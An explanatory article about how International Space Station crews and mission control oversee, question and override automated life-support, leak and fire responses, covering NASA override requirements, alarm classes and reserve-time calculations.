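# How spacecraft crews oversee and override automated life support and hull monitoring

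## How a spacecraft controls its air, watches its hull and alerts its crew

A crewed spacecraft's life-support system is the equipment and software that control cabin pressure, oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature, humidity and water. Other sensors detect escaping air, smoke and poisonous gas. Most of this runs automatically. When a reading goes out of bounds, software sounds an alarm, and for the most dangerous faults it also closes valves, stops fans or cuts power on its own. The crew and mission control on Earth then have to work out whether the alarm is real and whether the software responded correctly.

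Much of the practical experience comes from the International Space Station, which has housed crews in low Earth orbit since 2000. The station has a US segment and a Russian segment, each with its own computers and alarm panels. NASA runs the US segment and writes the standards that American crewed spacecraft must meet.

### What the air has to be

NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023) sets the acceptable cabin pressure for stays of unlimited length at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). The station stays between 14.0 and 14.9 psi, close to the sea-level pressure of 14.7 psi, according to *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025), a review of how the station handles emergencies.

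Pressure alone doesn't keep anyone conscious. What the body needs is enough oxygen pressure, meaning the part of the total pressure that oxygen contributes. Physiologists measure it in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), on a scale where sea-level air comes to 760. Inhaled air also picks up water vapour on its way to the lungs, and the vapour accounts for 47 mmHg, so the sum is:

inspired oxygen pressure = (cabin pressure − 47) × oxygen fraction

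At sea level, the pressure of oxygen in inhaled air is (760 − 47) × 0.21, or about 150 mmHg, where 47 mmHg is the pressure of water vapor in the airways. If a leak removes a third of the cabin's air without changing the mixture, the oxygen pressure falls to about 97 mmHg, well under the minimum of 127 that NASA specified for Gateway, a station designed to orbit the Moon. Adding oxygen helps, but oxygen-rich air feeds fires, so NASA's standard also requires that at least 30% of the cabin air be an inert gas, usually nitrogen.

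Carbon dioxide in air on Earth has a pressure of about 0.3 mmHg. For spacecraft, NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) gives a limit of 3 mmHg averaged over an hour. Crew members have reported headaches, blurred vision and poor sleep at 3.5 mmHg, and nausea and fatigue above 4.5. The station sometimes exceeds this limit. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) puts typical levels aboard at 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg, with a recorded peak of 14.9.

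How quickly a failure becomes dangerous depends on what has failed. A large opening in the hull can kill before anyone acts. In June 1971 a valve on the Soviet capsule Soyuz 11 opened at an altitude of about 168 km instead of 4 km, exposing three cosmonauts without pressure suits to near-vacuum and killing them all. A slower loss of oxygen can dull a person's reasoning without that person noticing, so NASA trains astronauts to recognise their own symptoms and to watch for them in each other. Such impairment also matters for overseeing software, because the person who has to judge an alarm may already be thinking badly.

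Carbon dioxide usually leaves more time. In weightlessness warm breath doesn't rise, and without a fan it lingers around the face. McCray and Sturtz (2025), in *Using CFD to Predict Inspired CO2 and O2 after Ventilation Shutoff*, simulated this for Gateway's living module. In their worst case, a single crew member could stay for 3 hours before exceeding the permitted exposure to carbon dioxide, and a second person nearby cut that to 2.4 hours. Oxygen would have reached its minimum at about 3.3 hours. These figures are partly extrapolated, and they are pessimistic because the simulated heads never moved. An earlier model, which treated a crew member as a small sphere breathing in all directions, had put the limit at 40 seconds. McCray and Sturtz judged that unrealistic, but the gap shows how much these estimates depend on the model.

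### How anyone notices a leak

Every spacecraft leaks a little through seals and joints, so the station's software uses two cabin pressure alarms to detect leakage above the expected level. One goes off when the pressure drops below a set value. The other goes off when the pressure is falling faster than a set rate and has already fallen by a certain amount. Chen and colleagues classify a leak as a rapid depressurisation at 0.87 mmHg per minute. Controllers on Earth look for much slower leaks by studying the pressure trend over days or weeks. The smallest leak they can reliably detect is about 2 mmHg per day.

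A large cabin makes small leaks harder to detect. At the station's present size, a loss of 0.45 kg of air a day would take about 157 days to lower the pressure from 14.9 to 14.0 psi. Automatic pressure control can also hide a leak, because it adds gas when the pressure falls. The station's software therefore stops adding gas once a depressurisation alarm goes off, so that the crew can measure the true leak rate.

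A drop in pressure shows that air is escaping, but not where. To find the leak, the crew close hatches one at a time and check which side keeps losing pressure. They can also stretch a sheet of flimsy material, called the hatch depress indicator, across an open hatchway and watch which way it bows. With the fans off, they may hear the hiss, and light objects set loose in the cabin will drift toward the hole. These methods take time, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Software designed to find pinhole leaks in International Space Station* cites an estimate that a hole 0.3 inches across would leave an astronaut two or three hours to find and repair it. The software, by John Crassidis of the University at Buffalo, is designed to find leaks by analysing how they disturb the station's motion.

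Most hull monitoring therefore relies on changes in the air inside, so it misses damage that hasn't let any air out. An impact that goes right through the hull sets off alarms, as NASA explains in an article about a damage-sensing material, but one that stops partway does not, and finding it takes a camera inspection or a spacewalk. Engineers have spent years looking for better methods. NASA tested two prototype wireless impact sensors in the laboratory and on a structural test version of one of the station's modules. For inflatable habitats, *Structural Health Monitoring Systems for Inflatable Softgoods Space Structures* describes sensors that could detect and locate damage in the fabric layers, though only in laboratory proof-of-concept tests. Pressure sensors are simple and measure the pressure loss that would harm the crew, but they detect damage only after air has started to escape.

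### Four classes of alarm

NASA's health standard requires a spacecraft to alert both the crew and people elsewhere when pressure, temperature, humidity, oxygen or carbon dioxide leaves its safe range. On the station, the caution and warning system announces faults through software, panels, lights and tones. It ranks the faults in four classes. The examples below come from a training manual that NASA wrote before the station was complete.

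| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A threat to life; the crew must act immediately | Fire, rapid pressure change or toxic air |
| Warning | A failure that needs immediate correction to avoid major harm to the mission, station or crew | High cabin pressure; loss of the main guidance computer |
| Caution | A fault that isn't urgent but could grow into a warning | Loss of the backup guidance computer |
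| Advisory | Information about status | An electrical switch has tripped |

A guidance computer has failed in both cases, but the class of the alert depends on what the crew have left.

Most alarms are undramatic. Tom Uhlig, a flight director at the European control centre for the station's Columbus laboratory, describes a night shift when a caution reported the failure of a memory unit whose backup had already taken over. The controllers spent the evening reading log files, and specialists later blamed space radiation. Astronauts must respond to an emergency themselves, but they need to deal with a caution only if the control centres have lost contact with the station. Anyone who sees flames or smells smoke can also trigger the emergency alarm by hand.

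Station crews have found the alert tones hard to tell apart in the first seconds, particularly on waking, and they have to float to a panel or laptop to learn what is wrong. Holden (2024), in *Alerts*, a NASA presentation to designers of commercial stations, reports that crews want prominent flashing lights and spoken alerts. Holden also warns that too many alarms become a nuisance and people stop responding to them.

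### What a person can do about it

If a smoke detector in the station's US segment gives three consecutive readings above the threshold, the software signals a fire and switches off the ventilation, including a cabin fan, because moving air would feed a fire and spread its smoke. Dust drifting into the detector can trigger the same response, leaving a crew member in a module with still air when there is no fire. Chen and colleagues count at least 20 automatic fire responses on the station in six years, all of them false alarms.

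The quickest thing a crew member can do is *acknowledge* the alarm by pressing a button that silences it. This records that someone has noticed and makes the cabin quiet enough to think in, but it doesn't change the automatic response, so the fan stays off.

Next, the crew *question* the alarm by checking it against a source that wouldn't share a fault in the detector. They look and smell for smoke, and sample the air with a handheld analyser that detects the gases a fire gives off. For a suspected leak, they would use a manual pressure gauge and a watch. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) describes NASA's deliberate policy of making sure crews can get the information they need without the onboard computers, which the emergency may have disabled.

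If the analyser finds nothing, the crew might *override* the software and command the fan back on while the fire response is still in force. NASA's rules require this kind of capability, except where taking over would itself cause a catastrophe. Overriding assumes that the person knows better than the software, and if there is a fire behind a panel, the restarted fan will feed it. An override also needs a command path, the physical and software route from a person's hand to the device. The station has far fewer hardware switches than earlier spacecraft. Its crews mostly press "software switches" on laptop screens, so a command that overrules one piece of software usually must pass through several others.

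More often the crew wait until they are satisfied that there is no fire, and then *restore* the system. Equipment that the software has shut down in the US segment stays off until the crew or mission control re-power it. Restoring and overriding may use the same command, "fan on", but an override contradicts the software's response, while restoring returns equipment to service once that response is no longer needed.

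The crew could also have prevented the episode by *inhibiting* the smoke detector beforehand, as they routinely do before housekeeping and other work that stirs up dust. With the detector inhibited, neither dust nor smoke can stop the fan, and the crew must rely mainly on their own sight and smell to detect a fire. Inhibiting an alarm is more drastic than suppressing it, because it removes the message as well as the lights and sound. When controllers suppress a caution to avoid waking the crew, its message still appears on the screens.

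### Automation, autonomy and distance

How much a person can do in such a case depends on how much of the work the designers have given to the machine. Engineers describe this with scales of automation, some longer than others. A short one for life support could run as follows:

1. The software displays readings, and people do everything else.
2. The software diagnoses a fault or recommends an action, and a person decides.
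3. The software prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves.
4. The software acts by itself and reports what it did, and a person can stop or reverse it.
5. The software acts by itself, and people have no time or no means to intervene.

The fan shutdown is at level 4. An automatic launch abort is close to level 5. A failing rocket may leave no time for anyone to decide, but a person may be able to inhibit the abort in advance. A single emergency can also involve more than one level. During a leak, the station's software detects the pressure drop and closes the valves that lead overboard, but people do most of the searching for the leaking module and close its hatch.

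An automated spacecraft may still depend on Earth. In its technical requirements for crewed spacecraft, NASA (2023) uses "automated" for control by a machine instead of a human, and "autonomous" for the ability to operate independently of any system on Earth. A spacecraft whose valves are controlled by a computer in Houston is therefore automated but not autonomous. A crew that has lost radio contact can work autonomously with hardly any automation, for example by finding a leak with a hand-held gauge and a printed procedure. NASA also requires that any function whose loss would be catastrophic be able to run autonomously, whether through the crew or the onboard software.

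Radio delay is negligible in low Earth orbit, but the station is sometimes out of contact, and its emergency procedures are written for a crew that may have to start without help from the ground. Farther out, the speed of light also delays communication. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the wait for a reply is at least 2.6 seconds, which makes conversation awkward but workable. The one-way delay to Mars varies from roughly 3 to 22 minutes as the planets move, so the wait for a reply varies from roughly 6 to 44 minutes.

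On a ship as roomy as the station, the 0.3-inch hole would leave the crew two or three hours, enough for two to four exchanges with Earth at the longest delay. A smaller cabin would empty faster. Tobias and McMillan put the size of Orion, NASA's capsule for lunar missions, at about 2% of the station's. By rough scaling, the same hole in a cabin of that size would leave two to four minutes, unless stored gas made up some of the loss. Near Mars, the crew would run out of time before mission control's first reply arrived.

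## Rules on crew override and command authority

A crew that can't wait for an answer from Earth needs both the authority to overrule its software and the controls to do so. For NASA missions, the basic rules on both are in a 2023 standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, which covers human-rating, the process of certifying that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. The standard applies to spacecraft that NASA develops or operates, and to any others that fly NASA's crewed missions. NASA carried its requirements over unchanged from an older procedural document.

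### What the override requirement covers

Under requirement 4.4.2, the crew must be able to manually override what NASA calls "higher level software control and automation", unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophic event, broadly one that kills or permanently disables someone aboard. NASA's examples of what the crew must be able to override are automatic aborts, configuration changes and mode changes. On that reading, if software seals off a module's ventilation after a smoke alarm, the crew should be able to reopen it.

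A neighbouring requirement, 4.4.1, already obliges designers to give the crew control wherever that would prevent a catastrophe, which would normally cover overrides. NASA stated the override requirement separately because software at the highest level of the system is so critical.

NASA involves people in launch aborts even though software is faster. A spacecraft must start an abort by itself when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically. But the crew and mission control must also be able to start one, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

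The exception in 4.4.2 lets a designer leave out an override when the handover itself is dangerous, for instance if a machine would run out of control before a person could take over. As worded, it does not apply where the handover is safe but the crew might then make a bad decision. Taking control of a fan after a smoke alarm harms nobody, even if restarting the fan might, so on a plain reading the rule still requires an override.

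Two other phrases leave designers more room. "Higher level" means the requirement doesn't cover every pump and valve. The explanatory note adds that manual control must be "feasible", a condition that the requirement itself lacks. A designer could argue that nobody can run a fast control loop by hand, and leave out the override without claiming that overriding would be catastrophic.

The managers of the program building the spacecraft settle such arguments with NASA's Technical Authorities, officials who oversee safety independently and whose funding doesn't come from the program. The two groups record their decision in the spacecraft's certification plan. The evidence NASA lists for certification includes proof that the override functions work and an analysis comparing how long crew procedures take with how soon the hazard takes effect. This analysis should reveal before launch if, for example,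 the crew would need four minutes to reach an override in an emergency that allows only three.

The published copy of the standard is still marked as an unapproved draft, although its cover gives an approval date of 12 December 2023. The marking appears to be a leftover. *7.24*, a page of NASA's software handbook, reproduces the override requirement word for word, and the handbook's history of that requirement lists only the original release.

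### Requirements that pull against each other

The override requirement is one of several that divide the work between crew, software and mission control.

| Requirement | What NASA requires |
|---|---|
| 4.3.3 | One inadvertent action by an operator, aboard or on Earth, must not cause a catastrophe |
| 4.3.5 | The spacecraft must have a way to limit dangerous behaviour by critical software |
| 4.3.6 | The spacecraft must detect and announce faults that affect critical systems or crew health |
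| 4.3.9 | Functions whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to run without Earth |
| 4.4.1 | The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft where the mission needs it, or where it would prevent a catastrophe or a forced early return |
| 4.4.2 | The crew must be able to override higher-level software, with the exception above |
| 4.4.3 | People elsewhere, usually in mission control, must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft under the same three conditions as in 4.4.1 |

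An override that is easy to reach is also easy to trigger by accident, so 4.4.2 and 4.3.3 are in tension. The usual remedy is a confirmation step. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces* (2025), a chapter of the human-factors standard NASA-STD-3001, requires one before any critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command. This keeps an accidental press from triggering the command, but adds a few seconds in an emergency.

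Confirmation is much less effective when a crew member intends an action but has misjudged the situation. NASA defines human error as an action that the person didn't intend or want, or a failure to carry out a prescribed action properly. An astronaut who restarts a fan because they wrongly believe there is no fire has done what they intended. Requirement 4.3.3 offers little protection against such misjudgements, and it's hard to see how it could without removing the override.

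Requirements 4.3.5 and 4.3.9 conflict in a different way, because designers must rely on software to keep people alive while assuming that it may go wrong. NASA concedes that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave hazardously, which includes producing a wrong output. The spacecraft therefore needs some way to limit the harm. A person need not do this, as the right method depends on the phase of flight and how quickly the hazard takes effect.

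A crew member turning a valve by hand could satisfy requirement 4.3.9. *HR-39*, another page of NASA's software handbook, goes further and calls for a spacecraft that can put itself into a safe state without help from the crew or the ground, since the crew may be absent or incapacitated. A designer who follows this guidance produces software that can act when nobody responds but that the crew can still stop.

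That arrangement works well if the crew are unconscious or thinking clearly. It is riskier if they are awake but short of oxygen, because they could switch off the response that would save them. None of the seven requirements includes a test of whether a crew member is fit to override. Adding one would also be risky, because a faulty test could lock out a healthy crew.

Requirements 4.4.1 and 4.4.3 let both the crew and mission control operate the same equipment. Neither specifies whose command prevails if an astronaut closes a valve and mission control opens it. NASA also doesn't require constant radio contact, so mission control may send commands based on old information.

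All of this depends on the crew knowing that something is wrong, which is the purpose of 4.3.6. NASA deliberately wrote "faults" rather than "failures". A fault is any undesired state of the system, including a software anomaly, while a failure means that something can no longer do its job. Reporting faults alerts the crew earlier, but announcing every fault would produce the flood of nuisance alarms that Holden warned about.

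### Whether a menu of options counts as control

NASA is strictest about steering. Under requirement 4.5.1, the crew must be able to control their spacecraft's flight path and orientation manually, except during part of the climb through the atmosphere. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the guidance software and command the flight control system directly. NASA states that being able to choose only from options the guidance software offers does not count as manual control.

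The reasoning also applies to cabin air. Suppose life-support software misreads a failed sensor as a leak and offers the crew three ways to isolate the module. The crew can choose any of the three, but they have no way to ignore the sensor, which would be the right response.

The standard does not rule out such a design for life support. Its general definition of manual control is bypassing automation to exert direct control, and this applies to any "space system or operation". But the notes to 4.4.1 leave the degree of crew control over each function to the individual program. If a computer can control a valve, NASA says, the designers "could" give the crew the same control. They could also combine several valves into one control, as a throttle does for an engine. Combining them is often sensible, since an astronaut in a hurry is better off with one command to raise the oxygen level than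 with six valve switches.

A stricter reading of 4.4.1 would require giving the crew direct control of a valve whenever that control would prevent a catastrophe. But someone would have to foresee the catastrophe during design to provide that control, and the hardest cases for an override are the ones nobody foresaw.

The human-factors standard comes closer to the flight-path rule. In its introduction to the automation requirements, NASA writes that systems must not depend so heavily on automation that people can't recover from an emergency or operate the system manually when the automation fails. That statement isn't a numbered requirement. The numbered one, V2 10165, gives a person the ability to override and shut down automated systems safely, but shutting down a faulty oxygen controller only stops its errors and doesn't supply any oxygen.

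In an overview of which parts of NASA-STD-3001 count towards human-rating, NASA lists V2 10165 among the requirements a spacecraft must meet. It puts the separate requirement on atmospheric control in a lower category, for requirements that enable or optimise performance.

NASA justifies manual steering on the grounds that it is fundamental to crew survival, and breathable air is equally fundamental. There are still practical reasons to treat steering and life support differently. Life support consists of many devices spread around the cabin, and a full set of manual controls would add weight, complexity and new ways to make mistakes. Crews also have other defences, such as masks, hatches and a return vehicle. These reasons justify not giving every valve its own switch, but they don't justify limiting the crew to the options that the software has chosen.

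### What the software must tell the crew

The right to override is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the software is doing. NASA therefore requires an automated system to show its current state, health and settings, along with a projection of what will happen next and how uncertain that projection is. The system must announce mode changes in safety-critical operations and make clear whether a person or the software is supposed to perform a task at any given time. NASA notes that earlier close calls in spaceflight happened because a person delayed an action.

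The crew decide when to use a decision aid, which diagnoses faults or recommends actions. The aid must explain its recommendation and the consequences of following it, and it must notify the crew when a problem is beyond its ability. If an automated system exceeds its safety limits, it must take protective action or prompt a person to take over, and it must stay safe if nobody does.

NASA acknowledges that more automation can reduce errors and workload but can also leave people less aware of what is happening and let their skills fade. The crew are then least prepared to take over when they have to.

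NASA requires that the crew be able to start an automatic emergency response by hand, through a control that doesn't depend on a display, such as a fixed button on a panel. It sets no matching condition for stopping one, so a spacecraft could have a fixed button that starts the fire response and only a laptop menu that cancels it. None of the automation requirements apply when a hazard would take effect too quickly for a person to intervene successfully. This exemption is realistic, but it means that whether the requirements apply depends on the designers' estimate of human reaction time.

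As a safeguard, the system must periodically remind the crew which alarms are inhibited. NASA (2026) revised the requirements for enabling, inhibiting and suppressing alerts in July 2026, but lists no changes to the automation requirements.

### Deep space and independence from Earth

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards for NASA Missions* (Bayt, 2024) sets separate human-rating rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit. It repeats the override requirement almost word for word, with the same exception, but changes the surrounding requirements. These rules don't apply to the Orion capsule or its rocket, which remain under the older procedural document.

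Alarms must reach the crew anywhere in the living space, and quickly enough for the hazard. Designers must first try to prevent human error, then make it less likely and let people notice and correct it, and finally limit the damage. The rules replace "autonomous" with "autonomous-from-Earth", which makes clear that the crew may do the work. Handling a slow hazard may not require independence from Earth if a return vehicle is present, because the crew can go home.

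Bayt also describes a failure that could disable an override. Spacecraft often run identical software on several computers so that one can take over when another breaks. If the software has a flaw, an unexpected condition may make every copy fail at once, and restarting the computers might take longer than the crew has. If the crew's only override is a software switch, it may fail too.

The preferred remedy is a backup that works differently, possibly with different software, and can control the hazard by itself. If there is enough time, a plan to restart or repair the software may suffice. As a last resort, managers may accept the risk, including for phases of flight when no recovery could be fast enough. None of these options specifically requires a hand-operated control.

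Omitting a requirement is harder than deciding how to meet it. The head of NASA's exploration directorate must endorse a waiver, and the agency's chiefs of safety, engineering and medicine and the director of the Johnson Space Center, or their delegates, must agree to it. NASA still has to evaluate whether the technical requirements are adequate for Mars, where the communication delay would make independence from Earth matter most.

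European engineers have a more graduated way to describe independence from the ground. The standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11C has four levels for routine operations:

- E1: the ground controls the mission, and the spacecraft handles only immediate safety.
- E2: the spacecraft carries out a schedule prepared on the ground.
- E3: the spacecraft adapts its operations to events.
- E4: the spacecraft works out how to reach goals that people have set.

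Two separate levels cover failures. At F1 the spacecraft puts itself into a safe condition, and at F2 it also resumes normal operations. The standard is for uncrewed spacecraft, so its levels involve only people on Earth, and none covers a crew running their ship by hand during a radio blackout.

### The commander and the flight director

Rank and agreed procedure determine who may decide to send the commands that technical requirements make possible. On the International Space Station, the crew code of conduct, published as US federal regulation 14 CFR 1214.403, makes the station commander the highest authority among the crew in orbit. The commander works under the direction of the flight director, who is in charge of the station's operations from the ground.

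The code lets commanders change the crew's daily routine on their own authority to deal with contingencies or do urgent work that protects the crew or the station. Otherwise, they are to carry out the mission as the flight director directs.

The emergency procedures give more authority to the people aboard. After raising a fire alarm, the crew report to mission control and follow its instructions, but Chen and colleagues write that the commander holds ultimate responsibility for the safety of the crew and station. The commander also decides whether to abandon the station because of a fire, consulting mission control when possible. The grounds for abandoning it are that the crew can't put out or isolate the fire without cutting themselves off from their return vehicles, or that they can't clean the air before their protective equipment runs out.

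The words "when possible" matter because a fire may also disable the radio, and a commander who had to wait for approval could lose the way out. Mission control may see a trend in the data that nobody aboard has noticed, and under the code a flight director could presumably direct the crew to leave. The two roles conflict only if the commander and flight director are in contact and disagree, and in that case only the commander can observe conditions aboard directly.

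When either the crew or the ground can switch a device back on, the device accepts the command regardless of the sender's rank and doesn't check whether the commander and the flight director agreed on it. The crew and the ground have to talk to each other to avoid sending contradictory commands.

### Commercial stations and private crews

NASA's rules apply to private companies mostly through contracts. The human-rating standard covers NASA missions, which NASA defines as those where it keeps both authority over mission decisions and responsibility for crew safety. A company's flight carrying its own customers to its own station would not meet that definition. NASA says the human-factors standard binds contractors only as far as their contracts or other agreements specify. The deep-space rules exclude low Earth orbit, where companies plan to put their stations.

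A company that wants NASA astronauts as customers may therefore have to accept the override requirement, while other companies can choose their own rules. NASA has said that a future revision of the human-rating standard should take better account of commercial partnerships. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses private launches and re-entries in the United States, has a looser rule on cabin air that doesn't guarantee the people aboard an override. Either the operator or the flight crew must monitor and control the air, unless the company shows that another method is equally safe.

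Private travellers also complicate the override requirement, because it protects "the crew". NASA defines crew as people trained to monitor, operate and control at least part of the spacecraft, and passengers as people with no mission task to perform. A private traveller can therefore count as crew, depending on their training and role. Chen and colleagues note that in a fire on the International Space Station, participants who aren't professional astronauts go to their Soyuz capsule unless the commander tells them otherwise. If a company flew only passengers and ran the station from the ground, nobody aboard would count as crew under NASA's definition, and the override requirement would apply to no one.

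## The International Space Station's automatic responses to pressure loss and fire

The International Space Station's designers wrote its emergency software to work alongside the trained crew normally aboard. The software responds automatically to rapid pressure loss, fire and toxic air, although the only poison it can detect is ammonia from the cooling system. Curry and Prokhorov (2004), in *Integration of Automated Safing Responses*, describe these responses as aids to the crew, who must still find the leak or fire and deal with it.

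### When the pressure alarm goes off

The alarm for rapid pressure loss triggers automatically only when pressure has dropped by a set amount and is falling by at least 0.87 mmHg per minute, presumably so that a momentary sensor error doesn't shut down equipment all over the station. The crew and mission control can also trigger the alarm manually. The crew may have reason to do so before the sensors react, because popping ears can be the first clue, as former station astronaut Robert Thirsk explains in *Crew response to rapid station depressurization*.

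A leak has to be fairly large to meet both conditions. According to *The International Space Station* (Dempsey, 2018), a book by NASA's flight directors, a hole 0.6 cm across would bring the station down to its minimum pressure in about 14 hours, and one 20 cm across would do so in about 50 seconds. The 14-hour figure implies that the pressure would initially fall by roughly 0.36 mmHg per minute, less than half the rate that triggers the alarm. A hole as wide as a pencil could therefore leak for some time before the pressure fell low enough to set off the station's separate low-pressure alarm or controllers spotted the trend. The same figures imply that a 0.3-inch hole would take nearly ten hours, so the estimate of two or three hours in Military & Aerospace Electronics looks too short for a station of this size.

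In August 2018 a 2 mm hole in a docked Soyuz capsule lowered the station's pressure by 1 mmHg per hour, about a fiftieth of the rate that triggers the automatic response. The pressure began to fall at night, and the crew traced the leak the next morning by closing hatches, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2018).

### The first thirty seconds

Once the alarm goes off, the software has 30 seconds to close every valve that leads overboard, in case one of them is the leak. It also shuts off the automatic gas supply, powers down equipment that thin air could damage, and stops the fans so that the crew can hear the leak. In the Russian segment, it starts using airflow sensors to work out which module is leaking. If the airlock is at a lower pressure than the rest of the station, the software lets air into it until the pressures match, because otherwise anyone inside might be unable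 to open the hatch.

If an open valve caused the leak, the emergency may be over within half a minute, but if the hull has a hole, the software can only make it easier to find.

### How long the crew have

Reserve time is the number of minutes left before the pressure falls to 490 mmHg (9.5 psi), the point at which some important equipment stops working. The station's computers calculate it with a formula that Tobias and McMillan also give for use by hand. With the rate of fall written as a positive number, the formula is:

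reserve time = (pressure ÷ rate of fall) × ln(pressure ÷ 490)

If the pressure is 740 mmHg and falling by 2 mmHg per minute, the reserve time is (740 ÷ 2) × ln(740 ÷ 490), where "ln" is the natural logarithm. This is 370 × 0.4122, or about 153 minutes. At a constant 2 mmHg per minute, the pressure would drop by 250 mmHg, to the 490 mmHg limit, in only 125 minutes. The formula gives a longer time because a leak slows as the cabin pressure drops.

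Closing a hatch can shorten the reserve time, because pressure falls faster when a leak drains a smaller volume of air. If the crew close a hatch that divides the station in half and they are on the leaking side, their pressure falls by 4 mmHg per minute and the reserve time drops from 153 minutes to 76. If they are on the other side, their pressure holds steady. Either result shows which half is leaking, but a crew on the leaking side lose reserve time faster until they reopen the hatch. The crew therefore recalculate the reserve time each time they close off part of the station.

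Lack of oxygen would impair the crew's thinking before the reserve time ran out. At 490 mmHg, the pressure of oxygen in inhaled air would be about 93 mmHg, compared with 150 at sea level. Tobias and McMillan put the 490 limit only slightly below the pressure at which the risk of oxygen shortage starts to rise. But NASA specified a stricter minimum for Gateway, 127 mmHg of oxygen. If oxygen stayed at 21% of the air, the cabin in this example would pass that minimum after about 47 minutes, with well over an hour and a half of reserve time left. Under the procedures, anyone who shows symptoms puts on an oxygen mask, and the whole crew retreats to a safe haven.

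The crew also retreats if the reserve time falls to ten minutes. NASA chose ten minutes to give them time to reach a part of the station they already know is sound and shut the hatch behind them. A 20 cm hole would leave less than ten minutes from the start, so the crew would go straight to their return vehicles.

### A gauge, a watch and a printed chart

A crew member can work out the reserve time without a computer, using a handheld pressure gauge and a printed chart called a nomograph. If the gauge shows 744 mmHg and then 740 mmHg two minutes later, the pressure is falling by 2 mmHg per minute. The chart converts the pressure and the rate into minutes of reserve time, so the crew member doesn't have to calculate a logarithm.

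Waiting longer between readings reduces the effect of a misreading on the calculated rate, but it uses up time. If the crew member misread the second value as 739, the rate would come out as 2.5 instead of 2, and the reserve time as about 120 minutes instead of 153. Over ten minutes, the same error would raise the rate only to 2.1.

Balmain and Fleming, who trained station crews for NASA, write in *A Methodology for Training International Space Station Crews* (2009) that the calculation isn't hard to understand, but that it has several steps and people can easily make mistakes during a fast leak. In the early years, instructors set the needle of the training gauge with a screwdriver and told the trainees how fast the pressure was falling. NASA later built a motor-driven gauge that instructors could adjust from a laptop as the trainees opened and closed hatches, so trainees could practise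 the whole calculation themselves.

NASA puts this effort into manual methods because its policy is that crews must be able to respond without the onboard computers. The policy is part of a principle that Tobias and McMillan call "Crew is Prime", under which the crew lead the response and must not depend on any action by mission control. The emergency procedures are therefore also printed in a "red book", with English on one page and Russian on the facing page. Crews still rehearse them, and NASA (2026) published a photograph of the astronaut Anil Menon reviewing the procedures aboard the station in August 2026.

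While the crew work, mission control helps when it can by checking the crew's calculations, scanning the station's data and bringing in specialists. The crew can begin without this help, but they usually need it afterwards to restore the station to full operation.

### Warn, gather, work

The crew's response has three stages, which NASA calls "Warn, Gather, Work". Someone raises the alarm if the software hasn't already done so, and calls out to anyone who may be too far from a speaker to hear. The crew then gather at an agreed place. For years this was usually the Russian segment, near the Soyuz capsules, but the crews of American commercial capsules now meet in Node 2, a US module next to their docking ports. One person keeps track of the pressure and the reserve time. The crew also silence the alarm, close any gas valves that someone has opened by hand, and re-establish contact with mission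 control.

The crew first check the return vehicle, which is also their last refuge, for leaks. If possible, they check it together with the module it is docked to. If neither leaks, they have more room to put on their pressure suits and may still have access to radio and command equipment that the return vehicle lacks.

Next the crew searches for the leak hatch by hatch. According to Thirsk, they first narrow it down to a third of the station, then to smaller and smaller sections until one module is left. Throughout the search, nobody closes a hatch between themselves and their return vehicle.

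The reason is that a closed hatch may not open again. Dempsey notes that a pressure difference of just 0.3% of sea-level pressure, about 2.3 mmHg, can make a hatch immovable because its area is so large. In the example above, the leaking half of the station was losing 4 mmHg per minute, so that difference would build up across the closed hatch in about 34 seconds.

This problem became harder to avoid as the station grew. In its first decade the station usually had one Soyuz docked, and the crew worked their way back towards it. From 2009 there were usually two, and NASA changed the procedure so that the crew nearer the leak stayed with their capsule while the others finished the search. The searchers no longer had to retreat into an ever smaller volume that lost pressure faster, but they might close a hatch with a useful module on the far side and be unable to reopen it. That would endanger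 the station even if everyone was safe.

NASA's first solution was the "tap technique". A crew member closes the hatch for a moment and opens it, then closes it for slightly longer, until they can feel which way the air is pushing. The method works, but it takes time and the hatch can still get stuck.

NASA then developed the hatch depress indicator, the flimsy sheet that bows towards a leak. It collapses easily, so a person can get through at any time, and it needs no power or software. Crews still use the tap technique on some Russian hatches.

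Once the crew know which module is leaking, they can search it with an ultrasonic detector and headphones. If they can't find or repair the hole, they remove important equipment and close the hatch. The module's remaining air gradually leaks out, and controllers on the ground switch off any equipment that would be damaged by running in a vacuum.

### How the station responds to smoke

In the US segment, a smoke detector shines a laser through the air and measures how much any smoke dims and scatters the light. The software declares a fire after three consecutive high readings, which can all come from a single detector. The Russian segment has both optical and ionising detectors, with one threshold for smoke and a higher one for fire.

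When the software raises a fire alarm, it stops the ventilation, closes the valves in the air ducts between modules and shuts off the oxygen supply. If the smoke is inside an equipment rack, the software also cuts power to the rack, which removes the most likely source of heat. These steps work well in weightlessness because hot gas doesn't rise and draw in fresh air, so without a fan, a fire uses up the oxygen around it and will probably go out.

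In the US segment, equipment stays off until the crew or mission control restores its power. Chen and colleagues note that the Russian segment differs, but they don't describe how its equipment restarts.

A crew member can raise the fire alarm manually with the "FIRE" button on an alarm panel or from a laptop, but sources differ on whether this stops the fans. Dempsey writes that an alarm makes the software turn them all off. Chen and colleagues, writing seven years later, say that ventilation keeps running after a manual alarm, to carry smoke to the detectors and help locate the fire. In June 2014, Russian crew members who saw smoke coming from a water heater used the manual alarm to stop the ventilation, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2014). The response may have changed since then, or it may differ between the two segments. A crew member needs to know which applies, because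 pressing the button could leave air flowing past a fire.

After gathering, the crew have to find the fire, which is often difficult because most equipment is behind panels. One person looks for failed equipment on a laptop, another pushes the probe of a gas analyser through small holes called fire ports, and a third coordinates. In 2009, the procedure for locating a fire in the US laboratory was 26 pages long. NASA later replaced long reference tables with an app that shows which ports to check when a particular device fails. The crew can search without the app, but they are slower and more likely to make mistakes.

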